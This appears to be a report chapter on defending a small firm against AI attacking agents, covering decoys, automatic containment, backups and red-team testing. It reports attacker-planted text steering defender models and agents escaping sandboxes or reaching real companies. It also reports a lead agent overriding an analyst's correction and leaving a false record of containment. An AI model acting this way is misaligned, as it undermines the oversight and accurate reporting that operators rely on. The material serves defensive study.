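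In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested stronger attackers. Before each attack, a model read the application's code and planned fake pages and credentials for it. When a visitor interacted with one of these, or attacked a page the plan had marked as risky, a router sent all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. On 40 web applications with known flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 broke into the real application 26 times without the defence and five times with it. Another attacker, ARTEX, broke in 20 times without the defence and never with it, although only 31 of its 40 defended runs were valid. On 20 further applications not used in the design, the defence reduced ARTEX's break-ins from 15 to none.

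ARTEX's exploits still worked in many of these runs, but on the copy. The router typically identified ARTEX within half a minute, after five or six requests. It never misidentified a harmless program that followed the application's links, but that program didn't log in, search or upload files as real customers do. The experiment also gave the attacker a single fixed connection. An attacker who changes address would look like a new visitor, and the router would have to identify it again. Roh and colleagues did not compare their design with blocking the visitor, which would be easier for a small company to run.

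Other evidence on fixed decoys looks much less encouraging. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that decoys planted in advance affected fewer than a fifth of an agent's steps on average. The paper's own system, which creates new decoys as the agent explores, drew about half of the attackers' tool calls. None of the four attacking models broke into any of 15 real applications, with three attempts at each.

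The two results are consistent because the decoys served different purposes. In *AgentSnare*, a decoy has to keep the agent busy while the real target stays reachable. In the router's case, a single touch is enough to raise an alert, even if the agent then ignores the decoy. Pellworth should use decoys as tripwires, as in the router's case.

Even tripwires work only if the agent does not recognise them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a penetration-testing agent identified open-source decoy systems 97% of the time when its prompt listed the signs to look for, and 19% of the time when it did not. An attacker can add such a list in minutes. Decoys can therefore slow an intruder and raise an alarm, but Pellworth should still fix a real weakness that has a decoy next to it.

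Legitimate agents can also use a decoy key. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent that already held the correct key used the decoy instead, and the defence cut it off. Pellworth might welcome this kind of false alarm, because a decoy key on the shared drive could have revealed, before the invoice agent reached the real one, that it was using credentials it found.

### Automatic containment

Software can contain an intruder by ending a session, revoking a key or isolating a machine. Ending a session forces the user to log in again, which changing a password may not do, because a browser that is already logged in may stay logged in. When a key is revoked, every program using it loses access. Isolating a machine blocks all its connections except the one investigators need.

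These actions can take less than a second. In a test on a cloud server, Ghifiardi connected a decoy login service to a gateway that controlled access to the records. The gateway refused the attacker's next request, which used a valid key, within 303 milliseconds of the start of the decoy login. A legitimate client then made 100 requests, and all succeeded.

A fast automated response does harm when the software is wrong. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four leading models of the time on a simulated intrusion, where they could read logs and emails, isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts. Whenever a model acted, it identified the real threat, but it usually acted against something harmless as well. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of its 40 episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 45%.

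Sonnet's lower figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it took no containment action in 37.5% of episodes. When it did act, it made a mistake 72% of the time. When text planted by the attacker fit the context, it also steered the models' actions in 15% to 25% of cases. Newer models may show more restraint, but a defending agent will always have to read material written by attackers.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily catch such mistakes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an exercise in which the lead agent isolated the wrong one of two gateways. An analyst agent had found the compromised gateway and objected, but the lead refused to change the target. The analyst's final record still listed the wrong gateway as contained.

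A company can decide in advance how much evidence each action requires. If P is the probability that an alert is real, C the cost of acting on a false alarm and L the loss that acting on a real one prevents, automatic action is worthwhile when:

P > C / (C + L)

Suppose a real intruder would cause a further $20,000 of damage if Pellworth did nothing. Needlessly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, so Pellworth should isolate one whenever the alert has more than about a 1% chance of being real. Needlessly taking the web shop offline for a day costs $5,000, which raises the threshold to 20%. An unusual login would justify isolating a laptop, but taking the shop offline needs stronger evidence, such as an alert from a decoy.

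The NCSC suggests judging automation by similar considerations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) lists them as the automation's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Ending one clerk's session scores well on all five, while shutting down the directory scores badly on most.

Attackers may also try to trigger containment themselves. If a few fake alerts could isolate all 80 laptops, an intruder could stop the business without breaking into anything else. Ghifiardi's gateway guards against this by accepting alerts only from a verified sensor, rejecting any that are repeated or more than 30 seconds old, and lifting each block after 15 minutes. Pellworth could also let the software isolate up to five laptops an hour and require a person's approval for more. The limit could be much higher at night, when isolating a laptop interrupts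 almost no work.

The containment software should be able to cut access and do nothing else. In the experiments with AI defenders on a simulated business network, attackers repeatedly captured the defender's management tool and used it to control the other machines. An intruder who captured a tool that can only cut access could cause an outage, but couldn't use it to read the customer database. Only a person should be able to restore access, from an account the intruder can't reach.

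### Cyber Shield and the case against it

Britain's government wants to go much further than automatic disconnection with Cyber Shield, a project the NCSC described in detail in July 2026. It would use "red" agents to search for weaknesses and "blue" agents to detect and contain attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the agents would share findings between organisations in real time, while automated systems scan British internet addresses for flaws and block malicious sites nationally.

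Sharing warnings between companies is the most attractive part of the plan. An agent that attacks a thousand companies has to use some of the same network addresses or methods on many of them. No company could arrange the sharing alone, but if the first ten victims could warn the others within minutes, the attacker would lose much of the advantage of working in parallel.

The plan was still far from deployment in July. CPO Magazine's *“Cyber Shield,” Britain’s Agentic AI Cyber Defense Project* reports that it had no timeline, published budget or named suppliers, and that automatic repair was a longer-term goal. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* quotes security specialists who doubt that organisations with old systems, weak passwords and poor visibility of their own networks could use it well. One of them, Michael Jepson, says most breaches come from process or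 configuration failures that an AI agent might not flag.

In September the NCSC published *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), in which the agency's David Chismon argues for caution. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works and loses little when one fails, but a defender's agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and it acts on systems the business depends on. A bad firewall rule can cause the same outage as an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, so defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers do.

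Barnes's results support him, since the models could find the threat but couldn't leave everything else alone. The argument is strongest for open-ended work such as rewriting firewall rules or patching a live payment system. It is much weaker for ending a session, where the software can check at once that access has stopped and a mistake wastes only a few minutes. For such actions, a person can take responsibility for a rule in advance instead of judging each case, and must do so if the intruder needs only an hour to succeed.

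The agency's two positions also conflict less than they seem to, because Cyber Shield is an attempt to build something that Chismon says does not exist yet. Martin reports that the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on making autonomous defence safe. In the meantime, Chismon recommends low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports, and continuing with ordinary security improvements.

Reading alerts is probably the most useful job for a defending agent at Pellworth. It could examine each alert as it arrives, collect the related log entries and phone the administrator about the few that look serious. If that cut the delay from eight hours to one, the chance of stopping the five-hour operation would rise from zero to as much as 72%, and the agent would not need the power to change any system. It might still miss a real attack or accept an explanation planted by the attacker, so any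 alert from a decoy should go straight to a person, regardless of the agent's assessment.

### Will agents stay noisy?

Much of this year's detection has depended on agents making thousands of conspicuous requests. Martin reported the NCSC's warning that this may not last, and the warning seems justified.

An operator can already make an agent quieter by slowing it down. Looking up all 110,000 entries in a directory at one a minute would take 76 days, which gives Pellworth plenty of time to find the agent by other means. But a better planner might need only 500 of those entries and finish in about eight hours. Better planning can therefore remove the trade-off between speed and stealth that protects defenders now. If a future agent needed eight steps and each had a 1% chance of raising an alert, Pellworth would notice it only about 8% of the time.

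Attacking agents leave traces in their writing that are hard to remove and can help identify the underlying model. Pasquini and colleagues built fake services that made an attacking agent write something, such as a note explaining a change, before handing over credentials. They used this writing and what the agents said about themselves to identify the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When they told six models to give a false name, writing style still helped to identify them. The method is useful for tracing an attacker that has entered a trap, but it doesn't help with agents that avoid the trap, and it can't identify models that are new to it.

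Pellworth can rely less on noise by watching the places that an intruder has to pass through. If the directory accepts privileged logins only from the administrator's separate machine, it can raise an alert whenever someone attempts one from anywhere else. If that alert works 90% of the time, it is more likely to reveal an intruder than 32 ordinary steps that each have a 5% chance of revealing one, and the intruder can't avoid it by moving slowly. The directory also refuses the login, so Pellworth learns about the attempt while the restriction is still working.

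### Limiting the loss

Some intrusions will succeed anyway. The NCSC advises business leaders to build the ability to recover quickly, according to Kascade's *AI is changing cyber risk faster than you think*.

Recovery starts with a backup that the intruder can't destroy. Pellworth's original backups sat on a storage machine that the directory controlled, so anyone who took over the directory could delete them. No agent on the network can reach an offline backup, such as a disk that someone unplugs after each copy. A storage service can offer similar protection by refusing to change or delete a copy before a set date, even for an administrator. The account that manages this storage should have no connection to Pellworth's directory.

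If Pellworth backs up nightly, restoring from a backup can lose up to a day of orders. If it keeps copies for only 30 days, they will all contain any records an intruder quietly altered 40 days ago, so it should keep a few older copies too.

Restoring a company is also a chain of dependent steps, so the chance of a failure grows with each step, as it does for attackers. If Pellworth has to restore 12 systems and each attempt has a 95% chance of working, the chance that all 12 work first time is only 54%. If practice raised the chance for each system to 99%, the chance for all 12 would rise to 89%. A full rehearsal also shows how long recovery takes. Copying four terabytes at 100 megabytes a second takes 11 hours, and reinstalling 80 laptops at 45 minutes each would take one administrator seven and a half working days. The administrator might then decide to keep ten spare laptops ready for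 the people who take orders.

Restoring the old systems also restores the weakness that let the agent in. Before reconnecting anything, Pellworth has to fix that weakness and replace every password and key the agent could have copied. Otherwise the agent can repeat the operation faster, because it already knows the network.

Backups can't undo the theft of data, but a company can limit what a thief could take by storing less, and this works equally well against any model. If 12,000 of Pellworth's 20,000 customers have ordered nothing for three years and no law requires it to keep their records, deleting them reduces the number of customers whose records could be stolen by 60%. Pellworth also has to delete those records from old backups or let the backups expire. It can leave card numbers with its payment processor.

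Finally, Pellworth needs a way to trade without its computers. With a printed price list, paper order forms and suppliers' phone numbers, staff might handle 60% of normal orders, which would cut the cost of a day without the web shop from $5,000 to $2,000. This would help during a long recovery. It would also let Pellworth contain an intrusion sooner, because taking the shop offline would be worthwhile once an alert had a 9% chance of being real, instead of 20%.

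## Testing defences for models that do not exist yet

Once Pellworth has set up its separate administration machine, decoys and offline backup, it needs to know whether they work. It can let a capable agent attack the network and see how far the agent gets, but the result applies only to that agent, and Pellworth will also have to withstand more capable agents released later.

A good test result can go out of date within months. If AISI had tested Zero Energy only with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, the network would have looked secure. By mid-November, OpenAI had two models that solved it in every completed run. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If specialists who measure these models misjudged how long a defence would last, Pellworth should not rely on its own guess about how long its defences will hold.

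### How large a margin

Pellworth can allow for this by testing its defences against more ability than attackers have today, and the growth in time horizons suggests how much more. AISI estimates that time horizons have doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models emerged in late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

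| Doubling time | Growth in task length over three months | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 1.4 times | 4.3 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.6 times | 5.9 times |

On the fastest estimate, a company that tests once a year needs a margin of about six, while one that tests every quarter needs less than two. Both figures may be too low, because AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded its trends.

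### Giving the agent a head start

Testers can approximate a future model by making the task easier for a current one. Suppose an operation would take an expert 20 hours. If the tester gives the agent everything it would have gained in the first 16 or 17 hours, the remaining work would take an expert a little over three hours. An agent that can finish that work roughly stands in for one that could do the whole operation, so the test provides a margin of about six times in task length.

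The chain formula gives a similar result. An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps completes 32 steps only 3.4% of the time. If it starts with eight steps left, it finishes 43% of the time, as often as an agent with a 97.4% success rate per step would complete all 32.

Different head starts stand in for different skills, so Pellworth needs several.

| What the tester gives the agent | Future skill it replaces | What the test examines |
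|---|---|---|
| The sales clerk's account and laptop | More convincing fake messages | How much one ordinary account can reach |
| Control of the web server | Finding an unknown flaw in the shop | Segmentation and limits on outgoing connections |
| A map of the network | Better exploration and memory | Whether a control works only while nobody notices the way round it |
| The administrator's password | Any method of stealing credentials | Whether the directory also checks which machine is logging in |

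The tester should use the strongest agent available and give it a large token budget. McFadyen and colleagues used data from runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and a test that stops much earlier may show only that the agent ran out of tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, ten runs would cost about $1,700. The public version of a model may refuse to attack anything, and a careless tester could record the refusal as a success for the defence. Pellworth would need a testing firm that has vetted access or runs a capable open-weight model.

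### One control that held and one that seemed to

Suppose a testing firm builds a copy of Pellworth's network and gives the agent the sales clerk's account. In ten runs, the agent never takes over the directory or opens the backups on the storage machine, so both controls seem to have worked.

According to the logs, the agent tried a privileged login to the directory in seven of the ten runs and was refused each time. It never contacted the storage machine in any run because it hadn't found it, so the firewall rule meant to protect the backups had no effect.

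For the second round, the tester also gives the agent the network map and the administrator's password. The directory still refuses every login because none comes from the separate administration machine. The storage machine also refuses connections from the laptop, as the rule requires. But the agent tries connecting from the computer that prints warehouse labels, which the rule omits, and opens the backups in six of ten runs. Pellworth replaces the rule with one that refuses every connection except those from the backup program, and the tester repeats the round.

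For each control, the tester should record whether the agent tried to get past it and failed, got past it, or never tried. A control the agent never tried to get past has not been tested, so the tester should supply whatever the agent was missing and run the test again.

A third round could start the agent on the administration machine. The agent would take over the directory, and Pellworth would learn which machine now needs the most protection.

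When a stronger model appears, the tester repeats all the rounds with the same starting points. It also helps to score partial progress, as AISI does with milestones on its ranges. If agents got through three of nine stages in spring and seven in autumn, Pellworth would know that its defences were weakening before any run succeeded.

### AISI searches its own cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of the cloud platform on which its researchers work. The models searched a staging deployment, a separate working copy used for testing, which held no real data. AISI gave them a head start by assuming that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine. From there, the models had to gain wider permissions, reach other researchers' data or obtain credentials.

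The teams tried three methods. A commercial coding agent reviewed the platform's source code, an autonomous agent probed the running copy, and a security researcher directed a model, approving each action before it ran.

Both methods that worked on the running system found the five-step chain that gave an ordinary user access to other people's data. AISI fixed it, along with several other problems in access control, infrastructure settings and the software supply chain. The whole project spent less than £1,000 on tokens.

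Reviewing the source code produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but many were wrong. An experienced engineer found that some reported flaws were not exploitable, some were deliberate design choices, and others were already covered by protections elsewhere in the code that the model had not checked. This method was the easiest to start but took the most human time. If a similar review produced 200 reports for Pellworth and each took 20 minutes to check, its only administrator would spend almost 67 hours on them.

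The exercise also tested AISI's monitoring, because the copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. The basic alerting product missed the autonomous agent, but a more advanced system flagged unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to assume credentials. A company that tests only whether an agent gets in would not learn whether its monitoring can detect one.

AISI plans to repeat the exercise as models change. The exercise covered only one platform, and AISI's engineers know far more about these models than most companies do, so the low token bill is a poor guide to what a similar search would cost elsewhere.

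### Nine government organisations

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions the centre ran, in which teams from nine government organisations used models to look for flaws in public code. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and Britain's science and technology department. In a month the teams recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, about £32 per finding. That figure excludes staff time, and the findings include weaknesses that other controls already covered. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

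One critical finding resembles Pellworth's firewall rule. A government service's protections worked against code changes proposed by strangers, which its designers had in mind, but did not cover comments. A stranger could start the same kind of automated process by leaving a comment. The process would then run the stranger's code, which could have exposed the keys the process held.

Teams reduced false findings by having models check each other or by starting with conventional scanners. One team passed each set of code through six agents in turn, and one agent lowered the severity of a finding after discovering a backup mechanism. A person still checked every line of the results. The centre concluded that agents produce findings much faster than people can confirm them, and that each one still has to go through the ordinary process for fixing flaws.

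The centre also found that many models scanned code about equally well if the system around them was good. Scanning code consists largely of separate searches. The choice of model matters more in a network attack, which needs a long chain of successes, because small differences in skill multiply along the chain. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, for example, while its successors always did. Pellworth can therefore use an older or cheaper model to look for individual mistakes, but it needs the strongest one to test whether its network can withstand an attack.

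The centre plans a second phase with more organisations and with private code. Confidentiality was not a concern in the first phase, because the code that the teams sent to the model companies was already public. A company that sends out its private code or network map has to consider who might see it.

### Keeping the test contained

A test like this deliberately runs a capable attacker. Martin reports that in 2026, models in poorly isolated tests reached real companies, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

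The agent should therefore attack a copy that contains no credentials that work on the real systems. If the tester copies Pellworth's shared drive unchanged, the copy will include the forgotten administrator key, which still opens the real directory. The tester should replace every key with one that works only in the copy, so that the test can still show whether the agent finds and uses it. The tester should also replace the real customer records with invented ones.

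The tester also has to check that the isolation works instead of trusting the settings. Before the agent starts, a person should try to reach an outside website and Pellworth's real network from every machine in the copy. An automatic check should repeat these attempts during the run and stop the run if one succeeds. If the agent's model runs on an outside company's computers, the only open connection should lead there, through a gateway that blocks all other traffic.

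Pellworth should test its own agents in the same way. Wilkinolls (2026), of the security company CyberCX, recommends telling an agent to bypass its controls inside a strict sandbox, on the principle that sound controls hold even against an agent told to escape. If the sandbox is one of the controls being tested, a second barrier should surround it, such as a machine with no route to Pellworth's network. OpenAI's agents got out of sandboxes that the company had already tested. Wilkinolls also wants every agent to have one named owner who can authorise a shutdown, which would be useful during a test too.

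A copy is an imperfect stand-in because it contains only what its builders knew about. AISI could say its findings applied equally to its real platform, but Pellworth might leave an old, forgotten server out of its copy. A security researcher who approves each action, as in AISI's third method, can check the real network for such omissions with much less risk.

### What a pass is worth

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, which proves that a route exists. McFadyen and colleagues' data for The Last Ones had five runs per model. If an agent fails in all five, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 45%. Ten failures in a row lower that limit to 26%, and it takes 29 to get it below 10%. Repeated runs also tend to fail for the same reason, so the real uncertainty is larger.

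If a control blocks an agent that already has the network map and the administrator's password, that is better evidence that the control works than any number of runs in which the agent couldn't find its way through the network. More skill at exploring or stealing passwords would not have helped the agent, because it already had what those skills would provide. To get past the control, a future agent would have to find a flaw in the directory software or take over the administration machine. The test can't rule out either, and its result applies only to the versions and settings that the tester copied.

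### Risks accepted in 2025

Companies leave some weaknesses in place on purpose. Suppose that in 2025 Pellworth knew its label-printing computer ran unsupported software. Replacing the computer would cost $3,000 a year, and losing the backups to an attack through it would cost $150,000. Such an attack would take an expert about a week, and Pellworth doubted that any expert would spend that long on a company that sells plumbing parts. It estimated the chance of an attack at 1% a year, for an expected annual loss of $1,500, so it reasonably kept the computer.

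That decision depended on experts being scarce. AISI's five-step chain, which one model found for less than £150, makes this assumption hard to defend. If the chance is now 10%, the expected loss is $15,000 a year, and replacement pays for itself at any chance above 2%. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC's advice also implies that organisations may need to review risks they once accepted as manageable.

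Martin quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, who warned in November about vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long" that attackers can now find and exploit on a large scale. The same article reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws discovered. The 10% is therefore a guess, and Pellworth shouldn't assume that every old risk has grown tenfold, but checking one takes an hour or two.

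Pellworth should write down why it accepted each risk, in terms that later events could prove wrong, such as "needs a specialist for a week" rather than "low likelihood". It should then review the accepted risks whenever a model completes a kind of test that earlier models failed. By AISI's figure, it would have roughly four to seven months before an open-weight model catches up. Other triggers for a review are a sharp fall in the cost of an attack, a new tool that automates it, a published flaw in the affected software, a network change that opens a new route, and a supplier upgrading the model in one of Pellworth's own agents. Each acceptance should also expire after, say, six months, in case nobody notices a trigger.

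### Where to spend if attackers can do anything

One objection to planning for ever more capable attackers is that it leaves no probabilities on which to base a budget. If Pellworth assumes that an attacker will get past every obstacle, either no defence seems worth buying or every defence seems equally urgent.

But even if we assume that an agent can cross every remaining link, it cannot cross one that isn't there. Controls also still differ in what they cost, which routes they remove and how much loss they prevent. The table considers each control on its own, using the earlier attack graph with two routes to the directory, one capable attacker a year and a loss of $400,000. It assumes that an offline backup would reduce that loss to $250,000.

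| Control | Yearly cost | Yearly saving if agents cross each link 30% of the time | Yearly saving if agents cross every link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backup | $3,000 | $7,700 | $150,000 |
| Separate administration machine | $30,000 | $20,600 | $400,000 |
| Closing the web shop's route | $5,000 | $9,800 | $0 |

The backup is worth buying against both the weaker and the stronger agent, so it should come first. The administration machine saves the most against the stronger agent but costs more than it saves against the weaker one. Closing the web shop's route is worth the cost only against the weaker agent, because the stronger one always gets in through the clerk's account.

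The objection is partly right, since the last column would be a bad guide on its own. It shows no benefit from closing the first of two routes, even though Pellworth has to close one of them first, and it leaves out the many attackers who use cheap models and give up early. Pellworth should therefore do the calculation for both kinds of agent. With $10,000 to spend this year, it could buy the backup and close the web shop's route, then save for the administration machine. Those two purchases reduce the losses the machine could still prevent, so the machine would pay for itself only once agents cross about half of the links they try. If the next round of tests shows agents crossing more than that, Pellworth should find the $30,000 for the machine right away.
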